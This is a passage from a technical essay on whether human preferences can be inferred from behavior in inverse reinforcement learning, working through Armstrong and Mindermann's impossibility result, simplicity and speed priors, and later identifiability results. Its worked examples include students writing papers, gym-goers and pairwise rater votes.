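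Kokotajlo answered that the degenerate pairs also imply something about bias, for instance that nobody is ever biased. He added that any description contains incidental facts about itself. Describing a number as "a row of twenty nines", for example, also shows how to spell "nines", which the number does not. If extra facts always meant extra complexity, the shortest program for the policy would be more complex than the policy, which is impossible by definition.

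Armstrong then compared the pairs to compressed files, with the policy as a picture and the bias function as another image. One file, compressed as far as possible, unpacks into the picture and perhaps a small blank image. A second file unpacks into the same picture and a complicated image. If the complicated image is at least partly independent of the picture, the second file has to be larger.

The independence condition matters because the size of the larger file depends on how the two images are related. If the second image is the photographic negative of the first, the file needs only an extra instruction to reverse the colors, but it might need to be twice as large if the second is an unrelated photograph. The conjecture is true if the bias function is at least partly like an unrelated photograph, whereas the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis requires it to be like the negative.

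Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming what he needed to prove. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the intended pair compresses to about the same size as the policy. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to construct the bias function from the policy. But he thought this claim needed support, and that the failure to find such a construction was evidence against it.

By this point the two were arguing about the same quantity. Armstrong had outlined half of the chain rule in a footnote to one of his replies. He noted that if n programs up to a certain length output the policy, then log₂ n extra bits are enough to pick out the one that also gives the bias function. Their remaining disagreement was about the burden of proof, and the past failures that Armstrong relied on to settle it are weak evidence.

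Armstrong makes a stronger claim in the discussion under *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A reader doubted that biases and preferences contain more information than behavior does, since human behavior contains so much. Armstrong replied that a fully rational account of a person explains everything she does and is strictly simpler than any account that includes biases. Proposition 7 shows that a rational account built from the policy is within c bits of the minimum complexity, but it does not prove that this account is simpler than every account with biases. Armstrong is therefore assuming something close to Conjecture 9.

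### Whether the brain contains a reward

The excess would be small if the shortest program for a person's behavior had separate parts for wants and limits, as in the example of the student with hundreds of deadlines. Armstrong thinks there is no natural fact that separates them. He sees dividing a person into a planner and a reward as a way of treating her, related to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict something by assigning beliefs and desires to it. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he distinguishes this from a preference stance, which we take to find out what someone wants so that we can satisfy it. A pair that is excellent for prediction could be useless for this purpose.

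Another participant in the exchange would be "astonished" if humans had a reward in their heads that drove their behavior. Kokotajlo largely agrees. He expects a better theory of the mind to describe many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward. People will then have to debate which components an AI should respect as wants and which it should try to improve on. Recording how people sorted 500 components would take 500 bits if the sorting followed no pattern, but far fewer if everyone accepted a simple principle for it.

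Kokotajlo suspects that Occam's razor is insufficient, and objects only to the arguments that Armstrong and Mindermann give for this. One of his own reasons is that a universe with very simple laws might produce beings who simulate ours and write out a person's entire policy in giant flaming letters. The shortest program for that person's behavior might then be one that runs the simple universe until the letters appear and reads them. No easily accessible part of that program would resemble the person's wants. He prefers a prior that penalizes running time because it might exclude such programs.

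Kokotajlo also describes a case where simplicity seems to work. A man gives little to charity, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. He might want to help the poor, with a separate excuse for each of these facts, or he might want his friends to think he wants to help the poor, which would explain all of them. Many people would prefer the second explanation because it is simpler, and Kokotajlo thinks they are using something like Occam's razor to infer preferences. But the case compares only two explanations that a person might sensibly offer. It leaves out the degenerate pairs, including the one in which the man simply wants to do whatever he does, so it doesn't show that simplicity would choose correctly among all the compatible pairs.

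### Inverting a physical theory

Even if the intended pair were the simplest, its negation would be nearly as simple, by Proposition 8. Armstrong thought this was enough to show that Occam's razor can't distinguish a person's reward from its opposite. Kokotajlo replied that the parts of any theory can be inverted so that the changes cancel. He argued that if this made Occam's razor fail here, the razor would fail everywhere, and it obviously works in science. Armstrong answered that the razor's success in science only shows how different preferences are, but he did not say what makes them different.

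A falling ball illustrates the difference. In the ordinary theory, the ball starts at a height of 20 meters and gravity lowers it to the ground, at 0, in about two seconds. In an inverted theory, the ball starts at −20 and gravity increases this number, so the ball again reaches 0 in about two seconds. Kokotajlo is right that the two theories are almost equally complex and that simplicity gives no good reason to prefer one. This does no harm, because anyone who uses the inverted starting point with the inverted law gets the right answer.

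Mixing the theories causes the trouble. If someone takes the starting point of −20 and applies the ordinary law, the ball starts underground and keeps falling. An assistant that learns a person's reward mixes theories on purpose, because it keeps the reward and replaces her planner with a better one of its own. This helps her if the assistant learned the intended reward, but if it learned the negated reward, it works against everything she wants, because the new planner doesn't cancel the minus sign as the old one did.

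*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* also compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels produce the same effects. Armstrong distinguishes two uses of Occam's razor: choosing between theories that agree on the data so far but may disagree later, and choosing between theories that will always make the same predictions. Physicists need only the first. An inverted theory always makes the same predictions as the original, so the razor's success in physics doesn't show that it can choose between a reward and its negation.

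Kokotajlo points out that separating laws from initial conditions is useful in physics. To ask whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet, we change the conditions and keep the laws. Under the absurd law that E happens whatever the conditions, publishing the codes would have changed nothing.

But physicists have evidence about laws that nobody has about planners. As one reader of the exchange observed, the same laws turn each state of the world into the next, so the history of events contains a huge number of their inputs and outputs. Experimenters can add more by setting up new conditions. Even a complete policy is only one output of a planner, and the input, the reward, is unknown. To get comparable evidence about the student, someone would have to give her a different, known reward and see what she did.

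## Proofs that the result survives weaker assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for a simplified agent that never randomizes, chooses based only on its current state, and acts in one environment before an observer who knows its whole policy. Their simplicity argument also considers only a program's length, not its running time. Real people and real observers fit none of these assumptions. The ambiguity mostly remains when the assumptions are relaxed, although some of the degenerate pairs need repairs and the greedy pair can fail.

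### Memory and chance

A policy in the theorem depends only on the current state, but people also act on what they remember. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting covers agents with a memory, because the state can contain the whole history. Suppose the student finishes her draft on the last evening only if she missed her previous deadline. If we split Drafted into two states, one where she missed that deadline and one where she met it, she has one fixed action in each. The same approach works for someone who cannot see everything that matters, if the state is a record of what she has observed.

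This makes the table much larger. Twenty evenings of writing or resting have about a million possible histories. The proof of Theorem 1 works for any number of states, but a task that never ends has infinitely many histories and uncountably many policies, so the simplicity results apply only to computable policies, just as they apply only to computable planners and rewards.

A deterministic agent can also look random. A student who goes through the digits of pi, one each evening, and rests when the digit is 8 or 9 will rest about one evening in five, with no obvious pattern. If the state includes the date, this is a deterministic policy.

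If the student's choice really is random, her policy gives a probability for each action, and planners have to return policies of this kind. The indifferent planner still returns her policy whatever the reward, so every reward still fits. Negating a compatible pair still gives a compatible pair. The greedy planner needs replacing, because it always takes the action with the highest reward and so can't return a random policy.

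A *softmax planner* can take its place. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which makes it a shortsighted version of Boltzmann rationality. The matching reward is the natural logarithm of the policy, log π(a | s). In a state where the student writes with probability 0.8 and rests with probability 0.2, the numbers are:

| Action | Probability | Reward, log π | Exponential of the reward | Reward plus 1 |
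|---|---|---|---|---|
| write | 0.8 | −0.223 | 0.8 | 0.777 |
| rest | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.2 | −0.609 |

The exponentials of the two rewards add up to 1, so the softmax planner writes with probability 0.8 and rests with probability 0.2. One reward is outside the permitted range of −1 to 1, but adding 1 to both puts them within it without changing the probabilities.

This repair has two limits. Rewards between −1 and 1 allow odds of at most about 7.4 to one, unless the planner scales them up first. An action the student never takes would need a reward of minus infinity. A planner that treats the rewards as probabilities avoids both problems (it can choose at random when they do not add up to 1). Its matching reward is the policy itself, 0.8 for writing and 0.2 for resting. These values are also fractions, as the simplicity proofs required, while log 0.8 is not.

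### What the log-policy reward is good for

A fully rational planner returns the same policy for R_π as the greedy planner does. Something similar is true of log π. Consider an agent that looks ahead and also enjoys being unpredictable, so that it earns a bonus equal to λ times the *entropy* of its choices, a standard measure of their randomness. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that for any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal for this agent and gives each state the value v(s):

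R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

The last two terms are the potential shaping defined earlier, with v in place of Φ. (Ng and colleagues write shaping with the opposite signs, which makes the potential −v.) If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is λ log π. With λ equal to 1, the student's average reward in the example is 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609), or about −0.5, and the entropy of her choice is about 0.5. The two cancel exactly, so every state is worth 0 and looking ahead does not change what the agent does.

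*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also counts how many of the reward's numbers a policy leaves free when the planner is known. The student's original task has three states and two actions, so a reward consists of six numbers. If the observer knows that she plans this way, and knows λ and γ, her policy leaves only three of them free, one for each state, compared with all six if the planner could be anything.

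In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) use the log-policy reward, log π, as a stand-in for a reward they cannot observe. They prove that if the agent does plan with an entropy bonus, log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Suppose the example is the student's only decision, and writing is really worth 1.5 to her. She writes four times as often as she rests, so resting must be worth about 0.11. Writing is better by about 1.39 under both her real reward and log π.

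Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the result depends on the discount factor and the transitions under which the agent acted. Under a different discount factor or different transitions, rewards that fit the behavior equally well can rank policies differently. The result also depends on the planner. If the student is a negated softmax planner with the reward −log π, she behaves exactly the same, but her reward for writing is lower by 1.39.

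### One reward for many environments

A person's wants should stay much the same when her circumstances change, and a single environment makes no use of this. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, make the environment an input to the planner. The behavior to explain is then a policy π_e for each environment e. They allow a different reward in each environment, but we can be stricter and demand a single reward R with

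p(e, R) = π_e for every e.

Even complete knowledge of how the student would act in every environment rules out no reward, because an indifferent planner can return π_e in each environment e whatever the reward is. Negating both the planner and the reward also still leaves behavior unchanged, with the negated planner defined by −p(e, R) = p(e, −R). In an example from Shah and colleagues, someone who acts optimally for a reward behaves in every task like someone who minimizes the opposite reward.

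This limits what Amin and Singh's experimenter can learn, even by setting the transitions freely. If the experimenter assumes that the student maximizes her reward, the experimenter can work out R almost completely from her choices, but assuming that she minimizes it would lead the experimenter to infer −R from the same choices.

The greedy pair does not always work under weaker assumptions. One counterexample uses the tired planner with the hand-in reward, and the earlier co-author who produces a draft only if the student stays out of the way. The student writes in Early when she is alone but rests there when she has the co-author. The greedy planner considers only immediate rewards, so to match this behavior it would need a higher reward for writing than for resting in the first case and a lower one in the second. No reward that depends only on the state and the action can meet both conditions.

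A rational planner with a single reward can still produce the tired student's behavior in both environments. Suppose she earns 1 for resting in Drafted and 0 for everything else. A rational planner that breaks ties in favor of resting will then write in Early when she is alone, rest in Early when she has the co-author, and rest on the last evening in both cases.

Some patterns of behavior rule out a rational planner with one reward of this kind. For example, a student might finish her own draft but leave a co-author's draft unfinished. Either action in Drafted ends the task, with or without a co-author, so a rational planner would compare the same two rewards both times and make the same choice.

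If the reward could depend on the environment, the greedy pair would fit again. "Drafted alone" and "Drafted with a co-author" would count as different states, and R_π could reward finishing in one and resting in the other. All the environments would in effect be parts of one large task, to which Theorem 1 applies directly. Forbidding such rewards is a substantive assumption about what people want, since many people care whether the work is their own.

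The simplicity results carry over in the same way. A short program can still run the planner in every environment and wrap the results in an indifferent planner, so Proposition 7 holds for the indifferent pair. Proposition 8 holds for negation. The guarantee holds for the greedy pair and its negation only if the reward can depend on the environment.

Shah and colleagues hope to exclude some explanations by requiring a simple planner that works the same way in similar environments. They consider this a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. They also accept that it does not exclude the negated reward.

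### Seeing only part of the behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, to separate the ambiguity about the reward from the difficulty of learning how someone behaves. The result still holds if the observer knows only part of the policy. Any planner and reward that together reproduce the whole policy also reproduce every part of it, so a partial record can't rule out any reward either. It also leaves the observer unsure what the person would do in the situations it does not cover.

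The earlier observer thinks the rational and tired planners equally likely and starts with equal belief in the three rewards. After seeing the student's whole policy, the observer gave the hand-in reward, the drafting reward and the negated drafting reward probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 and 0. If the observer has seen only that she writes in Early, four combinations of planner and reward remain, because either planner will write there with either the hand-in or the drafting reward. The probabilities are then 1/2, 1/2 and 0. She rests in Drafted under three of the four combinations, so the observer gives a probability of 1/4 to her finishing the paper, which she would never do.

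A simplicity prior does not help here either. Applying the operations behind Proposition 7 to the simplest pair that fits the partial record produces degenerate pairs with the same policy. These pairs therefore fit the record too, and they are at most c bits more complex than the simplest pair.

Observers can sometimes narrow down what an agent will do next if they assume more about it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI that maximizes expected utility according to its own model of the world. They assume that the observer can see the utility the AI earns, and that the AI's model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. They then ask what the AI would choose in a new environment.

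In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Two fifths of its patients have a certain blood pressure. At that level, A always works and B works half the time. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to this level. The data don't show what the AI expects for the other three fifths, so it may believe that A will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B for 20% to 80%. The AI could therefore believe that A's advantage over B is anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

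If more than two thirds of the patients had started at that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A's lowest possible advantage would be above zero. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose B. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for this kind of exclusion. They also show how the limits widen under weaker assumptions:

| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible advantage of A over B | Lowest possible advantage of B over A |
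|---|---|---|
| The AI's predictions match the observed results | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its predictions may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 for any event) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| When the observed measure shows health, the AI's own measure agrees at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The two measures of health may be unrelated | −1 | −1 |

Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a limit of −1 excludes nothing. In the last row, the AI may value something other than the utility the observer sees. The AI is still perfectly rational, but the observer can no longer predict its choice. The limits are also −1 if the AI knows that something about the environment has changed and the observer doesn't know how.

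These limits concern future behavior, and the observer gets them by assuming the planner and observing the utility. They do not help the observer in Theorem 1, who knows neither.

### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and one of the degenerate pairs looks slow. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner evaluates R_π for every action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy program. If a person has 100 possible actions and the policy program takes a million steps, the greedy pair takes about 100 million steps, while the indifferent pair takes about a million.

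A prior that favors fast programs, or *speed prior*, might therefore exclude the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time:

Kt(p, R) = min [ l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log t ],

KT(p, R) = min [ l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t ].

Here α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward, l is a program's length in bits, and t is the number of steps it takes to run the planner on the reward. The minimum is over all such programs. The first measure adapts one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) defines Levin's measure for a string as the smallest possible sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) explains that no time limit has to be set in advance, because the running time counts toward the complexity.

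KT penalizes slow programs far more than Kt does. Kt adds one bit each time the running time doubles, so the greedy pair gets only 6.6 extra bits for being 100 times slower. KT adds one bit for every step, which gives the same pair 99 million extra bits. A search that ran at a billion steps a second for the age of the universe would add only about 88 bits to Kt. Kokotajlo hoped that penalizing running time might exclude programs that simulate a whole universe to find one person's policy. KT would exclude them, but Kt might not, since even 2⁴⁰⁰ steps would add only 400 bits.

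Armstrong and Mindermann state in Proposition 10 that Proposition 7 still holds for the indifferent pair under both measures. They only sketch the proof, but this part is straightforward. The zero reward has a very short program, and the indifferent planner does not use it, so the pair is about as long and as slow as the policy program alone. Running any compatible planner on its reward also produces the policy, so no compatible pair can do much better.

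For the greedy pair and its negation, the proposition needs an extra assumption, that a planner can read the source code of the program that computes the reward. The proof then uses two wrapper programs:

- W takes a program α for the policy and turns it into a program for R_π. Given a state and an action, W(α) runs α on the state and returns 1 if α chooses that action and 0 if it does not.
- W′ takes a program for the greedy planner and adds a shortcut. When it receives a reward program, it checks whether the program has the form W(α). If so, it runs α once and takes the action α chooses. If not, it runs the greedy planner as usual.

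The shortcut never changes the planner's choice, because the action that α chooses is the one that W(α) rewards. W′ is therefore still the greedy planner, but it now runs the policy once instead of 100 times. In the example, the pair takes slightly more than a million steps.

The assumption matters more for KT than for Kt. In the original definition, a planner receives a reward function and can only look up its values. Such a planner could stop as soon as it found a reward of 1, the highest possible, but with 100 actions this would take about 50 lookups on average. The search adds less than six bits to Kt, which a slightly larger c can absorb, but it adds tens of millions to KT. The indifferent pair does not need the assumption, and by itself it shows that favoring fast programs does not exclude every degenerate pair.

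Proposition 10 does not cover the negation of an arbitrary pair, but the same idea works there. Flipping a sign whenever the planner looks up a reward multiplies the running time by a small constant, which adds a few bits to Kt. Under KT the flips add up, and negating a planner that looks up a million rewards adds at least a million steps. If planners can read source code, the negated planner can recognize a program of the form "the negative of R" and run the original planner on R directly.

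None of this shows that the intended pair is slower or longer than the degenerate ones. The fastest short program for a person's behavior might run the intended planner on the intended reward, which would be a version of the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis for speed priors. This is somewhat harder to satisfy because Kt and KT add the lengths of two separate programs, and so count twice any information that the planner and the reward share. The double counting hardly affects the degenerate pairs, since one of their two programs is always trivial, but a person's wants and biases may have a good deal in common.

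Armstrong and Mindermann expect similar tricks to work for many other measures of complexity, and conclude that no form of simplicity seems to be enough. Their expectation is reasonable, but they have proved the result only for K and outlined proofs for Kt and KT.

### Limiting one component or balancing the two

Limiting only the complexity of the reward does not rule out the indifferent pair, because the zero reward meets any such limit. Some people have suggested this limit because human wants may be fairly simple, but the indifferent planner fits with every reward below it. Limiting only the complexity of the planner fails for a similar reason, because the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be and R_π contains all the detail.

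Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to have similar complexity. This excludes the indifferent pair, the greedy pair and the negation of the greedy pair, because each has nearly all its complexity in either the planner or the reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build other pairs that split the complexity between the two. Suppose the student's policy covers several years. On even-numbered days, the planner follows her policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is 0. On odd-numbered days, the planner is greedy and the reward is R_π. This pair reproduces everything she does, and if her policy is about equally detailed on both sets of days, the planner and the reward are about equally complex.

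If the same habits govern all her days, each half may take nearly as many bits to describe as the whole. A strict limit on both components could then exclude this pair, but a cruder construction would still satisfy it. This construction splits the shortest program for her policy in two, writing the first half of its bits into the digits of a single reward and storing the second half in the planner. The planner reads the digits, joins the two halves and runs the result. A step limit ensures that it also returns some policy for rewards whose digits encode nonsense. If the program is a million bits long, each component takes about half a million, and splitting the program at a different point gives any other proportion.

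Stricter limits on the complexity of the planner and the reward do not help either. Together, the two determine the policy, so their complexities cannot add up to much less than the policy's. Limits with a lower sum would exclude every compatible pair, including the intended one. Slightly looser limits can admit a pair made by splitting the program in two.

Nobody has given a good reason to expect a balance. A person might have simple wants and many biases, or the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann write that most of the suggestions of this kind they have heard come from a desire to avoid their result, not from an understanding of planners and rewards. A balance requirement would also rarely rule out the negated planner and reward, because negating either one changes its complexity by only a few bits. A rule that accepts the student who wants to hand in her paper will almost always accept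 the one who wants it to stay unfinished.

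## Proofs of what can be recovered under added restrictions

If an observer has grounds to rule out some planners, Theorem 1 may no longer hold, and behavior can become evidence about the reward. How much the behavior reveals about the reward depends on which planners remain.

### When the observer knows the planner

Suppose the student is Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows this. An action's value is its reward plus the most she could earn afterward. Taking logarithms undoes the exponential in her choice probabilities, so in any state s

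log [π(write | s) / π(rest | s)] = (value of writing in s) − (value of resting in s).

In the original three-state task with the hand-in reward, finishing a draft is worth 1 and resting is worth 0. Starting a draft is also worth 1, because she could finish it later. She therefore writes 73% of the time in Early, 73% in Drafted and 50% in Blank. An observer who knows these frequencies can calculate the value differences of 1, 1 and 0.

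As with the planner that earns a bonus for randomness, this leaves three of the reward's six numbers free, one for each state, and the rewards that remain possible differ only by potential shaping. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, when rewards depend only on the state and the action, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. If a reward may also depend on the next state, its values for an action's possible outcomes can also change without changing the policy, as long as their average stays the same.

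These leftover differences don't change how policies are ranked in the environment where the observer watched the agent. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by these changes and a positive scaling. Every reward that fits the student's behavior therefore ranks her plans as her real reward does. The negated reward no longer fits, unless she is indifferent between all her plans.

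A perfectly rational agent reveals less about its preferences than a Boltzmann-rational one. If someone always takes coffee when offered coffee, tea or water, we can't tell whether she prefers tea or water. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes tea or water, and we can infer which she prefers from how often she takes each. Skalse and Abate show that in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some rewards make the same actions optimal but rank the other policies differently.

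Knowing the choice probabilities still doesn't settle whether the student is making a mistake on the 27% of evenings when she rests. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists use the same exponential formula but take it to describe people who always choose what is best for them, for reasons the observer only partly sees. The student may have had a headache on those evenings. An assistant will push her to write if it treats resting as an error, but not if it attributes resting to reasons it can't see.

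### What a second environment adds

A reward inferred in one environment may lead to bad choices in another. For example, the shaped version of the hand-in reward fits the student's behavior when she works alone. But it ranks her plans differently from the original reward when she has the co-author who produces a draft only if she doesn't interfere.

Watching her in both environments removes this ambiguity. The co-author swaps where writing and resting in Early lead, so a shaped reward can fit her behavior in both environments only if Drafted and Blank have the same potential. That leaves two free numbers instead of three. One adds a constant to both actions in Early, and the other adds a constant to every action on the last evening. Each changes the value of every plan by the same amount, so neither affects what she should do. This is a small case of the result in *Identifiability in Inverse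 Reinforcement Learning* that sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant.

With only one environment, changing the discount factor can also make two rewards that produced the same behavior produce different behavior. Suppose the student discounts the last evening by a factor of 0.9. A rival to the hand-in reward gives her −18 for starting the draft, 20 for having a draft on the last evening, and 1 more for finishing it. (Skalse and Abate put no limit on the size of a reward.) The 20 is worth 18 at the start and cancels the −18, so the rival produces the same behavior as the hand-in reward. At a discount factor of 0.8, the 20 is worth only 16. Writing twice then earns −18 + 0.8 × 21 = −1.2, so the best plan under the rival is never to start.

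A smaller change in the discount factor has the same effect if the charge and payment are larger. With a charge of 90 and a payment of 100, the recommendation reverses at a discount factor of 0.89. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any behavior, if the discount factor or the transitions change at all, the rewards that fit the behavior can differ about as much as a reward and its negative. The result about discounting requires only that actions have some effect on what happens next.

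These theorems compare how two rewards rank policies and ignore how much the policies differ in value. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, going from 0.9 to 0.89 changes the value of any plan in this two-step task by at most 0.01. Acting on the wrong reward among those that fit then reduces value by at most 0.04. The loss can be much larger in long tasks or after large changes.

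### Hyperbolic discounting

The standard planners in IRL discount exponentially, giving a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Much behavioral research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) works out what the behavior of hyperbolic discounters reveals about their rewards.

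Hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds. In Skalse and Abate's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterward have a reward of 30. With the discount parameter k equal to 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than the 0 from going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

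The discount function does not determine how a planner handles this conflict. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of planner. A *resolute* planner keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* planner buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner foresees that it would go home, so it never buys the membership.

For naive and sophisticated planners with Boltzmann noise, behavior again determines the differences in value between actions but leaves one number per state undetermined. Skalse and Abate prove this for tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. They do not have a matching result for resolute planners, whose behavior can depend on the time as well as the state.

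The leftover freedom is more harmful here, because the person's own discounting is often not what we want to help her with. An invented rival reward for the naive gym-goer shows why. Suppose she gets 1 from buying a membership, loses 1 by exercising, and gets nothing from it afterward. Her choices have the following values:

| Choice | Original reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | 1 |
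| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise at the gym | −16 + 30/2 = −1 | −1 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | 0 |

The values are the same under both rewards, so she behaves the same way, usually buying the membership and then usually going home. Under the original reward she wants the benefits of exercise but puts off exercising, while under the rival she just likes joining gyms. An adviser who discounts her future consistently, with an exponential factor of 0.9, should get her to exercise in the first case (the plan is worth 8.9) and leave her alone in the second. The adviser can't work out which to do from her behavior, even knowing exactly how she plans.

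Skalse and Abate prove that this is almost unavoidable. In nearly every environment that ends after a fixed number of steps, each reward has another that produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception they leave open is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one, which is ½ for the gym-goer. Even then, some environments have the problem if they are long enough for the two kinds of discounting to diverge.

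### How wrong the assumed planner may be

Nobody knows exactly how a person plans, so it matters how much error in the assumed planner the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate make this precise by first choosing which rewards count as equivalent, such as those with the same optimal policies. The inference tolerates the difference between the assumed planner and the real one if an observer always infers a reward equivalent to the true one.

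They prove that, provided the assumption works when it is true, it is robust to a different real planner exactly when that planner treats each reward as the assumed planner would treat an equivalent one. For example, suppose a student is noisier than the observer thinks, with half the assumed exponent. She acts on the hand-in reward just as the assumed planner would act on half of it. Halving a reward does not change how it ranks policies, so the observer still gets the right ranking.

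Skalse and Abate apply this test to the three planners that most IRL methods assume:

| Assumed planner | What the observer wants to know | Real planners it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | the optimal policies | any that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most likely |
| Boltzmann-rational | the ranking of all policies | Boltzmann-rational with a different amount of noise |
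| Rational with a bonus for randomness | the ranking of all policies | the same, with a different size of bonus |
| Perfectly rational | either | none |

The restriction in the top row of the table is fairly loose. For example, it allows someone to choose the best of three options 50% of the time, the worst 40% and the middle one 10%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would still learn which option is best, but would rank the other two in the wrong order.

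The tired student does not meet even this condition, because with the hand-in reward her best action on the last evening is to write, but she always rests. An observer can misjudge the size and shape of random errors and still find the optimal policy, but not if a habit makes a mistake the most common choice. This makes precise Armstrong and Mindermann's worry that systematic errors distort the inference.

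Any error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward wrong. Suppose one student has the hand-in reward and another has the rival reward, which subtracts 18 and adds 20. Both discount at 0.9, so they behave identically. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.8 will infer the same reward for both, but at 0.8 their real rewards have different optimal plans, so the inferred reward must be wrong for at least one of them. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong beliefs about the transitions. However small the mistake, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

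Small errors in measuring the policy can be just as damaging. If a student writes rather than rests 50.1% of the time, an observer with limited data may estimate 49.9% and conclude that she prefers resting. Skalse and Abate show that every planner whose output changes smoothly with the reward has this problem. But their proof relies on rewards that make the agent, like this student, barely care what happens. They think such rewards are unlikely and suggest excluding them.

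Inference with an imperfect planner can still be useful, even though these results show how it can go wrong. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used IRL to learn travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. Choosing a route is the kind of narrow task for which Christiano expected a simple model of human error to be good enough.

When several rewards fit the data, an assistant can still choose its actions to limit the damage. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods pick one of these rewards and act as if it were the true one. They propose instead choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across all of them.

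The assistant that looks after a paper for ten evenings shows the difference. Suppose the student herself has worked on an earlier paper for ten evenings in a row, and we know that her total was at most 2 below the best possible. Leaving the paper alone may then be better than working on it by up to 0.2 per evening, while working may be better by up to 2. The assistant's options compare as follows:

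| Assistant's rule | Regret if leaving is better by 0.2 | Regret if working is better by 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always leave | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Work with probability 10/11 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

If the assistant picked a reward under which leaving is slightly better, it would always leave and risk a regret of 20. With no limit on her errors, the best it could guarantee was a regret of at most 10. Just knowing how far she can fall short lowers that bound to about 1.8.

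### Attention and reward in comparisons

Sometimes an observer knows the form of a planner but not its settings. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who choose between two options, as raters do when they judge two answers from a chatbot. In this model,

log odds of choosing one option = default + attention × reward difference.

The default is a tendency to favor one option for reasons other than reward, such as its format or the order in which the two appear. Attention measures how strongly the real difference in reward affects the choice, and is never negative.

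With no default, an attention of 1 and a reward difference of 0.5 give log odds of 0.5, so the rater chooses the better option 62% of the time. An attention of 0.5 and a reward difference of 1 also give 62%. A near-even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that raters seldom notice. More votes give a better estimate of the product of attention and reward difference, but they can't separate the two. Halving attention also roughly quadruples the minimum number of votes needed to tell which option is better.

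What the votes reveal depends on how tightly the observer restricts the settings:

| Assumption | What the comparisons reveal |
|---|---|
| Attention and default can be anything for each pair | nothing about the reward |
| No default, attention can differ between pairs | which option is better, unless the votes are evenly split |
| No default, the same attention for every pair | all reward differences, up to a common scale |

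With unrestricted defaults, any reward fits the votes, as in Theorem 1. Ruling out defaults excludes the negated reward, because attention cannot be negative.

The usual way to learn from such votes, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a single score and uses the difference in scores as the log odds. It works if attention is the same for every pair. Xing shows that it can otherwise get the order wrong even when most people choose correctly every time. Suppose A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and raters find B and C much easier to compare than the other pairs:

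| Pair | Reward difference | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest because it beats C by a wide margin, even though a majority prefers A to B.

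If single scores explain the votes, the log odds around any loop must add up to zero, because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In these data, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so no set of scores can fit them exactly.

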